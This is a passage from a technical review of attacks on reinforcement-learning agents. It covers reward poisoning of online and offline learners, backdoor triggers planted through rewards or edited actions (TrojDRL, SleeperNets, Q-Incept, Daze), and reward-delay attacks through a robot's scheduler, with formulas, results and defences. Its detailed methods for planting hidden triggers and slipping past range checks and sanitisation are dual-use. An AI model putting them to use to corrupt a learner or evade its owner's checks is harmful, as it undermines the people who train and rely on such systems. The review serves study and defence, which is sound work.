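The learned attack did much better when it started from the hand-designed Fast Adaptive Attack and learned only what to add. On the row of five states with Δ = 1, the combined attack took about 13 steps to permanently install the target policy, compared with 30 for the hand-designed attack alone. On the grid, it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500 for one of the two targets. The hand-designed attack starts with the state farthest from the victim's starting point, which for this target lay in the middle of the path the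 attacker wanted to teach. For the other target, the path began at the farthest state, and learning brought little improvement.

The attacker first had to train for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each against simulated copies of the victim, which requires full knowledge of the victim and its environment. That is a lot of training for an attack that lasts 13 steps, though it might be worthwhile against many identical victims.

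All of these victims kept their Q-values in a table. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a DQN that was still training but had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole for 200 steps. The naive attacker subtracted 1.1 from every reward, enough to make dropping the pole worthwhile. The TD3 attacker made the DQN's performance collapse much faster than the naive attacker did. But Zhang and colleagues had frozen every layer of the victim's network except the last, to keep the attacker's input small. This made the victim much simpler than an ordinary DQN, and it is unclear whether the method would scale to a full network.

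### Rewriting stored data

An attacker who changes the rewards in a stored data set can study all of the data in advance, but cannot influence what the learner experiences next. Any good behaviour in the data remains visible to the learner.

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed attacks of this kind for learners that use the data to build a model of a small environment. Zhang and colleagues relied on that paper for the main step in their attack for the threshold Δ₃, where they calculate false rewards backwards from a desired table of Q-values.

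Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the 2019 attack assumes a learner that can find the best policy in the whole environment. Modern offline learners are deliberately pessimistic, avoiding actions that the data do not cover because they cannot check whether those actions are good. Such a learner finds roughly the best policy that the data support, and an attacker can only change which of the supported policies looks best.

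Their *policy contrast attack* tries to swap the good supported policies with a bad one:

1. The attacker reverses the sign of every reward and trains on the result. The outcome is close to the worst policy that the data support.
2. The attacker trains on the true rewards to find a good policy, gives a low reward to every record whose action resembles that policy's, and trains again to find another good policy. It repeats this until it has five.
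3. In the data that the victim will receive, the attacker raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy's, with the largest increases for the closest matches.
4. It replaces the rewards for actions close to any of the good policies with a low value. If an action is close to both a good policy and the bad one, the attacker raises its reward.

The attacker needs the full data set and a learning algorithm of its own, but doesn't need to know the victim's algorithm. In the experiments, the attacker and victim always used different algorithms. Each attack could change any single reward, and the rewards in total, by no more than reversing the signs of a random 30% of rewards would require.

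The table shows the victim's score after training, averaged over five runs. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-expert" data mix mediocre and expert behaviour, and "replay" data contain everything a learner stored while training up to the mediocre level. The last two columns show earlier attacks, built around a random policy and adapted from online learning.

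| Data and victim | No attack | All rewards reversed | Policy contrast | 30% reversed | Random policy promoted | Random policy inverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| HalfCheetah replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 |
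| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Walker2d replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
| Hopper replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 |

Policy contrast was the most damaging limited attack on four of the six data sets and lowered the combined score by 32%, a modest result for an attacker who can see all the data. On HalfCheetah replay data, promoting a random policy almost destroyed the victim's performance, while policy contrast lowered the score by only 6.5 points. This result does not fit Xu and colleagues' argument that attacks built around random policies should be weaker because pessimistic learners mostly ignore policies that the data do not support. Replay data might support a random policy better because they include a learner's poor early attempts, but promoting a random policy had no effect on the Hopper victim, which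 also trained on replay data.

The Walker2d victim trained on medium data still scored 67.7 after the attacker reversed every reward. All its data came from one mediocre policy, so a pessimistic learner had no much worse behaviour to imitate. A narrow range of behaviour in a data set can protect a learner better than accurate rewards can, at least against an attacker who cannot add records.

Halving the largest change permitted per record made the policy contrast attack slightly more effective. The total change allowed stayed the same, so the attacker could alter more records and make more good policies look bad. Raising the total also helped the attacker. Xu and colleagues tried the attack on four learners using the same poisoned Hopper data. It harmed all four, but AWAC performed much better than the others.

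### Why the attacks cannot be ranked

Almost every one of these experiments gives the attacker different knowledge, different limits and a different definition of success.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Limits | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VA2C-P | The learning algorithm and each batch before the update; the white-box version also knows the policy | Root-mean-square change per update; number of updates | Low average reward during training, or a high share of target actions |
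| Action evasion and inducing | Each state, action and reward as it occurs | Largest change; share of steps; total per episode | Low score for the best policy found |
| Distance penalty (2023) | Each state and action as it occurs, plus a target policy | Largest change; in some tests, total change | Small average distance from the target |
| TD3 attacker | The environment, the algorithm and the full Q-table | Largest change | Few steps without the target policy in place |
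| Policy contrast | The whole data set | Largest change; total change | Low score for the final policy |

The choice of limit can determine which of two attacks looks more restrained. An attacker who changes 1% of rewards by 25, as in the Hopper experiment, alters fewer rewards than one who changes every reward by 1, but alters each of them by more.

| | Largest change | Share altered | Average change | Root-mean-square change |
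| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of rewards by 25 | 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Every reward by 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first attacker alters a smaller share of rewards and makes a smaller average change, while the second scores lower on the other two measures. A root-mean-square limit of 1 would rule out the first attack, and a limit of 1% on the share of steps altered would rule out the second.

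How successful an attack appears also depends on the measure used. An attack that delays learning by half the training period considerably lowers the average reward, but does not affect the best policy found if the learner catches up by the end. Distance from a target policy does not measure harm, since a learner steered toward an expert policy may score as well as it would have without the attack.

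A successful attack on one learning algorithm does not show that the task itself is vulnerable. Most experiments from 2020 to 2024 tested a task with only one or two learning algorithms and a single set of limits. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still described research on the security of reinforcement learning as comparatively limited.

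## Experiments that use reward to plant a hidden trigger

A backdoor is harder for the learner's owner to notice than the attacks described so far, because the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears, whereas those attacks make the learner score badly or behave strangely all the time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that appear in a single step, such as a patch in the image, from patterns spread over several steps, such as a sequence of actions. In each of the three attacks below, the triggered behaviour is a single target action, whatever the situation.

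To plant a backdoor, the attacker inserts a trigger into a small share of the training observations and uses the rewards on those steps to teach the agent a target action. Researchers measure the attacker's control by the attack success rate, which is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. To measure how well the backdoor is concealed, they use the normal return, which is the reward the agent earns when the trigger is absent.

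### TrojDRL: a fixed bonus and penalty

*TrojDRL* (2019) was the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. It targeted agents learning Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of each state's value. At regular intervals, the attacker stamps a small grey square on the game image and sets the reward to +1 if the learner takes the target action and −1 otherwise. In a stronger version, the attacker also replaces the learner's action, alternating between the target action and other actions.

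The penalty is as important as the bonus because the algorithm reinforces actions according to their advantage. If every triggered step gave a reward of +1, the agent would learn to predict that reward whenever the square appeared, and no action would have an advantage over the others. The untargeted version of the attack exploits this by rewarding random actions with +1, which teaches the agent to act almost at random when the trigger appears.

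In a later version of the paper, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In all five games they report, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, the backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 frames with the trigger on screen, compared with 723 for a normal agent. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent lasted 660 frames and the normal agent lasted 613.

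The attack was sensitive to its schedule. In Breakout, it failed when the attacker concentrated all 20,000 alterations at the start, middle or end of training. It also failed when the attacker made a million alterations or used the bonus without the penalty.

### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

A fixed bonus for the target action may be smaller than the later reward the learner loses by taking it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that no fixed pair of rewards, +c and −c, works in every environment. For any c, they construct an environment in which the target action gives a reward of c once and nothing afterwards, while another action gives −c at first and then c on every later step. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, those later rewards add up to 9c after discounting, so the other action has a total value of 8c and the target action only c.

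In the proof, the environment is chosen after the attacker has chosen c, so the proof does not rule out a large enough c for any particular environment. But a large c can harm the agent's normal behaviour. In a second construction, the learner can take a short or a long route to a goal, and the long route passes through one more state where the trigger might appear and add the bonus. If the trigger appears with probability β and the goal gives reward G, the learner prefers the long route once βc exceeds (1 − γ)G. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 and a trigger on 0.1% of steps, any c above 10 makes the learner take the long route even when no trigger is present.

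SleeperNets instead calculates a different reward for each triggered step:

delivered reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ · V(next state)

Here V is the expected return from the next state under the learner's current policy. The learner values an action by adding γ · V(next state) to the reward. This cancels the −γ · V(next state) term in the delivered reward, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10 whichever action the learner takes, the delivered reward is −8 for the target action and −9 for any other. Adding 9 to each gives values of 1 and 0. The learner would still value the target action 1 higher than the others even if it led to a much worse state.

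A second correction preserves normal behaviour. Adding the trigger changes a state's value, and the learner would pass that change back to the previous step. The attacker therefore adjusts the previous reward by γ times the difference between the state's value without the trigger and its value with it. With both corrections, every normal state keeps its original value. The optimal policy in the poisoned environment then acts optimally in normal states and always takes the target action when the trigger appears.

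The attacker does not know the value function V, so it waits until an episode ends and estimates V from the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. This requires write access to the stored episodes before the learner trains on them. TrojDRL's attacker, by contrast, must decide at each step without seeing what comes next.

With no limit on reward size, SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% in six environments, and its normal return was at least 96.5% of an unattacked agent's. Without control of the learner's actions, TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 57% in Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, to 99.8% in Breakout. In a car-racing game it was 73%, but normal return fell to 27% of its usual level. These figures are averages over three runs with the best setting tried for each attack. SleeperNets was sensitive to its settings in Highway Merge, where its best average with c = 5 was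 33.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.7. One success and two near-total failures would give that result.

The attack's main weakness, which Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the altered rewards can grow without limit, so an owner who scans for outliers may find them.

### Start, prosper and terminate

In a later paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) took up this weakness. They added the bounded-reward rule, which defeats the earlier attacks.

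The learner begins in a state called Start, where it has two actions. The target action leads to Terminate, which ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to Prosper, where the learner receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. Neither action gives an immediate reward, so the action leading to Prosper has a discounted return of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

Natural rewards range from 0 to 1. When the trigger appears in Start, the attacker can favor the target action most by setting that step's reward to 1 for that action and 0 for the other. The target action is then worth 1, because nothing follows it. The two actions are worth the same at γ = 0.5, and the target action is worth less than the other at any higher γ.

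The table also gives the rewards that the earlier attacks would need, ignoring any triggers that appear later in the episode.

| γ | Target action, given a reward of 1 | Other action, given a reward of 0 | Fixed rewards of ±c succeed if c exceeds | SleeperNets' reward for the other action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | −9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 49.5 | −99 |

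TrojDRL's stronger version forces the learner to take the target action, but that does not change these values. It only gives the learner more examples of the episode ending.

A long stream of future rewards prevents the attack only if the learner would lose those rewards by taking the target action. If rewards are limited to a range of width 1, changing the triggered step's reward can work only where the target action reduces the learner's discounted future reward by less than 1. This limit is a simple case of the result by Rangi and colleagues that attackers cannot achieve some targets when rewards are bounded. In Breakout, standing still for one frame usually loses no future reward, so a bonus of 1 is enough.

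### Range checks and reward clipping

The corresponding defence is a range check, which takes one line of code and flags any reward below the environment's minimum or above its maximum. It never raises a false alarm if the owner has the range right. Clipping instead replaces an out-of-range reward with the nearest permitted value. In the example with γ = 0.9, a range check would flag SleeperNets' reward of −9. Clipping would change it to 0, leaving the target action with a value of 1 against 9 for the alternative. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the unrestricted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets gave rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

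SleeperNets rewrites episodes after the learner has stored them, so any reward check or clipping has to run when the learner reads the data for training.

An attacker can also pass the range check easily by using only reward values that the environment itself produces. TrojDRL was meant to stay within the normal range, and its +1 and −1 do fit a scale normalised to run from −1 to 1. But a game like Q\*bert never gives a negative reward, so a check based on the game's actual rewards would catch the −1. *TooBadRL* (2025) suggests setting the bonus to the highest reward seen during an initial period without tampering. A range check can't detect that bonus but does limit its size, which protects the learner mainly when taking the target action would lose it a lot of reward.

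### Q-Incept: changing the recorded action

Rathbun and colleagues' 2025 attack, Q-Incept, makes the target action look good by giving it credit for what other actions achieved. The attacker waits for an episode to finish and then edits the stored record:

1. It estimates how good each action was, using a Q-network of its own that it trains on the learner's untampered experience.
2. It selects a small share of steps, favouring those where the action was clearly good or clearly bad, and adds the trigger to their observations.
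3. If the action was good, it changes the record to say that the learner took the target action.
4. It sets the reward to the highest seen so far if the recorded action is now the target, and to the lowest if it is not.
5. It adjusts the previous step's reward to offset the change, as far as the natural range allows.

In the example, the learner leaves Start by the other action and then does well. The edited record shows that it saw the trigger, took the target action, received a reward of 1 and then did well. With γ = 0.9, the target action now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, while the other action is still worth 9.

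Rathbun and colleagues prove that this works in any environment for an idealised attacker who knows the true Q-values and can make the environment carry out the best action whenever the learner picks the target action. They prove only that the target action is at least as good as the others, so ties are possible. The practical attack approximates these abilities with a learned Q-network and edited records.

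### Results under the reward limit

In the 2025 experiments, all three attacks could only use rewards within the range seen so far. The learners used PPO. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network, and Safety Car is a simulated robot car that must reach a goal safely. The table gives success rates in percent, each averaged over five training runs.

| Environment | Target action | Steps with trigger | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
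| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 22.5 | 55.6 | 100 |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 4.4 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 13.5 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 5.6 | 0.1 | 93.2 |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 61.6 |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 54.0 | 87.0 | 100 |

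The next table gives the normal return from the same experiments.

| Environment | No attack | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q\*bert | 17,322 | 17,617 | 16,840 | 18,381 |
| Frogger | 380 | 366 | 367 | 392 |
| Pacman | 629 | 671 | 666 | 583 |
| Breakout | 477 | 455 | 443 | 461 |
| CAGE-2 | −45.2 | −53.1 | −50.2 | −45.5 |
| Highway Merge | 15.17 | 15.11 | 15.14 | 14.85 |
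| Safety Car | 12.03 | 10.86 | 9.23 | 12.00 |

The limit weakened the earlier attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, most in tasks where a single wrong move can do serious harm. Both almost always failed in Frogger, where moving down at the wrong moment can end the game. The limit hardly affected them in Breakout. Tampering more often did not help. In Frogger, TrojDRL had a 44% success rate and SleeperNets 46% when the trigger appeared on only 0.1% of steps, far better than at 0.3%.

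The comparison may somewhat disadvantage SleeperNets. Its formula subtracts the whole value of the next state, so when that value is large, the rewards for the target action and for every other action all fall below 0, and clipping them to 0 erases the difference. TrojDRL avoids this problem because, after clipping, the target action still gets the highest reward and the other actions get the lowest. TrojDRL still failed in most of these environments, so the main conclusion does not depend on how SleeperNets was set up.

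Q-Incept works because it changes the recorded actions. On CAGE-2, a version that chose steps and rewards the same way but left the actions unchanged never got above 5%. Q-Incept usually changed the action on about half of the steps it altered, but on CAGE-2 it did so on about 87% of them.

Q-Incept had the most trouble in Highway Merge. Rewards there are always positive, so the attacker cannot punish the learner for ignoring the trigger, and the learner converges before the attacker's Q-network becomes accurate. When the researchers gave the attacker a fully trained Q-network from the start, success rose from 62% to 93%. The attack also needs the trigger to appear often enough. In Q\*bert, success was 98% with the trigger on 0.03% of steps but only 21% at 0.01%. In Pacman, with the trigger on 0.1% of steps, success fell to 60% and varied widely from run to run, and normal return was 457,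 compared with 629 without an attack. Returns also varied widely among unattacked Pacman agents, so some of that drop may be chance.

Q-Incept also worked against DQN in Q\*bert, with a success rate of 93% when it altered 0.5% of the data. In this test, the attacker edited records after the learner drew them from its replay buffer, because edits made early in training lose their effect as the policy changes.

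### Looking for the backdoor

A range check does not flag Q-Incept's rewards, but the changed actions could reveal the attack. An owner could compare the training data with a separate log of actions that the attacker cannot access, though the 2025 paper does not test this. Training is also slower under Q-Incept than under SleeperNets (730 versus 1,038 steps per second on the same machine) because the attacker must train its own network.

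Most defences look for the trigger or its effects. The 2019 version of *TrojDRL* describes an attempt to find altered data by grouping similar patterns of activity in the agent's network. The attempt failed, probably because 20,000 altered states among 80 million were too few to form a group. Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network, arguably found the targeted backdoor in Breakout, but it missed the untargeted one, which has no single target action to search for.

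Another defence, state sanitisation, uses clean observations to learn what normal ones look like and removes whatever does not fit. Against Q-Incept with an ordinary trigger in Q\*bert, it cut the attack's success rate to 18% while keeping the return high. But it left a visible smudge where the trigger had been. An attacker who knew about the defence could train the agent to respond to the smudge and later show it the original trigger, which the defence would turn into the smudge. No setting of the defence stopped this adapted attack without ruining the agent's play.

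Researchers are still developing defences that act after training. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), for example, defends an agent at test time with Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible sequences of actions. Attacks have also become more practical. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) considers robots with several sensors, only some of which an attacker can influence. Its attack inserts printable triggers during training at the states where the choice of action matters most, and it outperformed earlier backdoors on a real TurtleBot3 robot. An earlier attack, BadRL, also targeted critical states, but it succeeded only 0.2% of the time in the SleeperNets tests on Highway Merge, where such states are rare.

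Some newer attacks plant a backdoor without changing rewards. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) did this by editing the weights of a trained network, without using any training data. The backdoor evaded two leading defences.

Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, uses a tampered simulator that cannot read or change rewards. When the trigger appears and the learner does not take the target action, the simulator carries out random actions for the next few steps. If the learner does take it, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the learner choose again from the same state. Random actions usually earn poor rewards, so the learner comes to prefer the target action when it sees the trigger. The rewards are all genuine, so checking whether they fall within the expected range would not detect the attack.

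With the trigger on 0.3% of steps, Daze reached success rates of 98% to almost 100% in four Atari games. On three simulated control tasks with continuous actions, it reached 92% to 99% with the trigger on 1% of steps. TrojDRL and SleeperNets did much worse on the control tasks, but Daze's designers had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions themselves. The backdoor carried over to physical robots. One accelerated into another robot at an intersection, and a robot waiter turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. Defences that compare observations with clean data would be hard to use here, because the owner only has data from the tampered simulator.

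## Experiments that delay or reorder true rewards

In 2022, Sarkar and colleagues tested an attacker who can choose when each reward reaches the learner but cannot change its value. Their work is still the main study of timing attacks on deep reinforcement learning. In two Atari games, delaying rewards by a few steps stopped a deep Q-learner from learning to play, even when the attacker rearranged the rewards at random. Making the learner adopt an action of the attacker's choice required a more careful attack, and the evidence that this works is weaker.

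### A scheduler that can read memory but not write to it

A robot's scheduler controls which program runs next. On a car that is learning to keep its lane, a compromised scheduler could delay the program that computes the reward. The reward would then arrive several steps late, and Q-learning would credit it to the wrong action.

The attack targets systems like the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a widely used software framework for robots whose scheduler is a replaceable component called an executor. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) describes an alternative executor that needs only minor changes to one that comes with ROS 2, and *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) lists many other customised versions. Engineers often have good reasons to replace the executor, so a malicious one could go unnoticed for a long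 time if it did nothing blatant. The attacker must first break in, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) names exposed debug ports and firmware updates among the possible entry points.

The attacker in the experiments can also read the learner's memory, including its whole Q-network, but cannot write to it. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this is realistic because attackers have used side channels, such as patterns in a processor's cache, to infer secrets from other robot software, while the isolation between programs makes writing much harder. But a deep Q-network typically has more than a million weights, which change throughout training, and copying them all through a side channel at every step would be difficult. Sarkar and colleagues also suggest that the attacker has access to the operating system's kernel. That would make reading easy, but such an attacker could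 usually rewrite the rewards too and would not need a timing attack.

### Five rewards under two sets of rules

The attacker stores recent true rewards and chooses which one to deliver at each step. It discards any reward older than a set number of steps. One reward enters the store and one leaves at each step, so the attacker has no choice until it has built up a reserve, which it can do by waiting.

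In a *reward delay attack*, the attacker may deliver stored rewards in any order. In a *reward shifting attack*, each reward carries a secure timestamp, and the learner checks that each one is newer than the last. The attacker can still deliver rewards late or skip some, but cannot go back to one it has skipped.

Suppose five actions by the car earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, −1 and 0. It steers back to the middle of its lane on step 1 and drifts over the line on step 4. The attacker holds one reward of 0 from the step before these five and may deliver rewards up to three steps late. The table shows one example of a reward delay attack and two of reward shifting attacks, with the step that earned each delivered reward in brackets.

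| Step | True reward | Free reordering | Shifting: steady delay | Shifting: delay, then skip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (step 0) | 0 (step 0) | 0 (step 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 (step 2) | 1 (step 1) | 1 (step 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 (step 3) | 0 (step 2) | 0 (step 2) |
| 4 | −1 | 1 (step 1) | 0 (step 3) | 0 (step 3) |
| 5 | 0 | −1 (step 4) | −1 (step 4) | 0 (step 5) |

With free reordering, the car receives the reward for steering back when it drifts over the line, and it is penalized for the harmless action that follows. The timestamp check would catch this on step 4, when a reward from step 1 arrives after one from step 3. Both shifting attacks pass the check. In the last column, the attacker skips the −1, so the learner never receives a penalty for crossing the line. Skipping a reward also uses up one step of delay, so the attacker must wait again before shifting more rewards.

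In the paper's prose, the shifting attack moves rewards to later steps, but in its pseudocode, read literally, the attack moves them to earlier ones. The attacker collects eight rewards, discards the oldest few and releases the rest in order. On that reading, the learner matches the released rewards with its steps from the beginning. If the attacker collected the five rewards in the example and discarded the first, the −1 would land on step 3, before the car crossed the line. Moving a reward to an earlier action should do less harm than moving it to a later one, because the earlier action may have helped to earn it.

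### Training the attacker

The learner's next Q-network depends on its current one, its latest step and the reward it receives. Training is therefore a Markov decision process, and an attacker can learn to steer it. The attacker's state is the learner's Q-network, the latest step and the stored rewards, and its action is to choose which reward to deliver. Sarkar and colleagues trained a second deep Q-network to make this choice. It learned during the attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues' TD3 attacker was trained beforehand for thousands of episodes on copies of its victim.

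Strictly, the argument applies only to a learner without a replay buffer. The learners in the experiments had one, but the attacker's state did not include it, so the attacker could not predict the next update exactly.

The attacker also needs its own reward. Its real goal concerns the learner's final policy, which exists only after training, and a single reward at that point would make it hard to tell which of the attacker's many choices had helped. The attacker therefore receives a stand-in reward at every step. To compute this reward, it simulates one update of the learner's network with the rewards it has just delivered, then converts the resulting Q-values into probabilities, with higher-valued actions getting higher probabilities.

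For an untargeted attack, the stand-in is:

attacker's reward = − sum over all actions of (new probability × old Q-value)

Suppose the learner's Q-values for two actions are 2 and 0. If the update leaves them unchanged, the action probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, the probability-weighted sum of the Q-values is 1.76, and the attacker's reward is −1.76. If the update makes the two values equal, the sum falls to 1 and the attacker's reward rises to −1, so the attacker learns to undo the learner's preferences.

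This measure relies on the learner's own Q-values, which are wrong early in training or after a successful attack. Pushing the learner away from them may then improve its policy. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate critic on the true rewards.

For a targeted attack with one target action, the stand-in is 1 if the simulated update makes that action more likely and −1 if it makes it less likely. The size of the change doesn't matter, so raising the action's probability from 30% to 31% gives the same value as raising it from 30% to 60%.

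Sarkar and colleagues also tried a targeted attack that follows a fixed rule rather than a learned one. In states where the attacker wants a particular action, the attack delivers the highest stored reward if the learner ranks that action first and the lowest if not. In all other states, it delivers a stored reward at random. This rule can backfire when the learner explores. For example, if the target action is standing still and the learner ranks it first but randomly moves instead, the move earns the high reward. Checking the action the learner actually takes would avoid this mistake and would not require reading the Q-network at every step.

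### Results in Pong and Breakout

The learner and the attacker were both duelling double DQNs. Double DQN uses one network to choose the next action and another to value it, which reduces overestimation. A duelling network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Rewards could arrive up to eight steps late in most tests and up to 16 in some. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so an eight-step delay lasts about 0.13 seconds if each step is one frame, or about half a second if each step covers four frames, as is usual in DQN training.

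The experiments compared the trained attacker with two simple baselines, one that delivered a random reward from the store at each step and one that delayed every reward by the full eight steps. The learner was tested after every training episode.

The worst possible score in Pong is −21, because a game ends when one side has 21 points. Under the trained attack and both baselines, the learner scored close to −21 in Pong and close to 0 in Breakout, while normal training worked well. Increasing the maximum delay to 16 steps made the attack very slightly more effective.

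These results are strong evidence that short delays can ruin this learner's training, but they reveal little about the trained attacker. All three attacks pushed scores almost to the minimum, which left little room for one to outperform another. The scores also don't show that the learner learned an especially bad policy, since an untrained player loses nearly every point in Pong too.

A learner that fails within a fixed training period may just be learning more slowly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also took a network that could already play successfully and continued training it under attack. Its score fell steeply as training went on, and the simple baselines did as much damage as the trained attacker. Delayed rewards can therefore destroy a skill as well as prevent one from developing. The paper's discussion of this test includes no comparison with a pre-trained network that continued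 training without delayed rewards, which would strengthen the case because restarting training can itself disturb a network.

### Checking the order of rewards

The timestamp check gave little protection. Under the trained shifting attack, the learner's score in Pong was close to −20, or about one point won per game. In Breakout, the score stayed far below the normal level. Skipping a random number of rewards also did severe damage, though less than the trained attack, and the gap widened during training. This is the only untargeted test in which training the attacker clearly helped. Pre-trained networks also lost their skill under both versions of the attack.

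The fixed-delay baseline would pass this defence's check, because delaying every reward by eight steps keeps the rewards in order. That baseline brought the Pong score close to −21 without any knowledge of the learner.

The defence fails because the learner checks only that each reward's timestamp is newer than the last. If the learner also recorded when it took each action, it could match each reward to the action that earned it, and a steady delay would be obvious. Missing timestamps would also reveal skipped rewards. Sarkar and colleagues present the order check as a minimal defence and suggest that stronger ones will often need hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised.

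Incomplete checks of this kind are common in robot software. *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 241 timing bugs in eight robotics and self-driving projects. In about a third of them, programmers had specified a timing rule incompletely. For example, a widely used program for tracking a vehicle's position checks that motion readings fall between two camera images but doesn't detect when some are missing. Another 24% came from rules that were absent or only assumed. ROS can attach timestamps to data automatically, but developers often fail to carry them through a long chain of calculations. A reward computed from several sensors could easily lose its timestamp this way.

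### What the targeted results rule out

In the targeted tests, the attacker tried to make the learner stand still in states where a well-trained network would have moved. The success rate was the share of visits to those states in which the learner stayed still. The trained and rule-based attacks both had considerably higher success rates than the baselines in both games. The trained attack became more successful as training went on. Allowing delays of up to 16 steps made no difference.

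General failure to learn does not explain the higher success rates of the targeted attacks, although a learner that has learned nothing might also stand still. The baselines ruined the learner's play just as thoroughly, but their success rates stayed roughly constant, at a level that Sarkar and colleagues attribute to chance, or fell slightly in Pong.

The tests do not show, however, that the attacker can teach a policy whose actions depend on the state, because a learner that always stood still would have a success rate of 100%. Tests with a different target action, or with different actions in different states, would have been more informative, as would a report of what the learner did outside the target states. The paper's text does not give the number of training runs, which matters because a badly trained Q-network can settle on a single action by accident.

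What a timing attacker can do also depends on the game, because the attacker can only deliver rewards that the game has recently produced. In Pong, a learner that stands still keeps losing points, which gives the attacker a supply of −1s to deliver whenever the learner prefers to move. Breakout has no negative rewards, and a learner that stands still soon stops hitting bricks, so the attacker has only zeros to deliver. The attack still beat the baselines in Breakout, presumably because exploration and lucky bounces still earned some points.

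Most steps in either game earn no points, so moving a point to another step makes a large difference. In lane keeping, the paper's main example, the reward might instead change smoothly with the car's distance from the centre. A reward from a fraction of a second earlier would then often be almost the same as the current one, so short delays may do much less harm. The researchers did not test such a task.

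### Delaying programs without controlling the scheduler

Sarkar and colleagues cite two earlier studies of attacks on the timing of physical machines. Neither study involves a learner, but this work is relevant to how much access an attacker needs.

*Butterfly Attack* (Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can destabilise a machine by making one of its less important programs run less often. The paper's simulated electric car runs two programs on one processor. A positioning program has priority and takes 10 milliseconds out of every 15. A motor controller needs 5 milliseconds out of every 30 and always finishes 15 milliseconds after it is due to start. The attacker interrupts the GPS messages so that the positioning program runs only every 60 milliseconds. The controller then sometimes finishes after 5 milliseconds and sometimes after 15.

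Although the controller is never later than before, the motor becomes unstable. For this motor, the guarantee of stability requires that

shortest delay + 1.13 × variation in delay ≤ 15.06

The left-hand side is 15 before the attack and 5 + 1.13 × 10 = 16.3 during it. In a second simulation, jamming three of every four GPS messages made a quadcopter unstable in the same way. The motor controller worked under a steady delay but failed when the delay varied. The deep Q-learner failed under both kinds of delay, so making delays predictable would not have protected it.

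The other study, by Li, Wang and Zhang (2021) in *Chronos*, concerns timing interference in autonomous machines. The basic method in this field, summarised by Li, Sudvarg and colleagues (2024) in *Demo*, is to run an unprivileged program that competes for resources the processor's cores share, which slows critical programs until they miss their deadlines. *PolyRhythm* (2022), which shares two authors with the reward-delay paper, slowed programs on a Raspberry Pi 3B significantly more than earlier methods had. *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference* extended this work to two physical robots (an arm and a small wheeled robot) and six simulated systems. Long, crude delays often triggered fail-safes, such as stopping the robot. Most robot software also filtered out occasional errors, so an attacker had to cause several mistimed steps in a row to do harm.

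An attacker who can only slow programs down can neither choose which reward to deliver nor read the learner's Q-network, so they could not carry out the targeted attacks as tested. But in the untargeted attack, fixed and random delays did as much damage as the trained attacker. That attack therefore needs neither ability and might require far less access than the paper assumes.

The attack would work only if the learner uses whatever reward is available at each step. If the learner waits for the right reward, slowing the reward program only slows training. Atari software returns the reward together with the next frame, so the researchers had to rearrange rewards within their own training code. They did not compromise a scheduler or delay a reward on a robot.

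### Follow-up work since 2022

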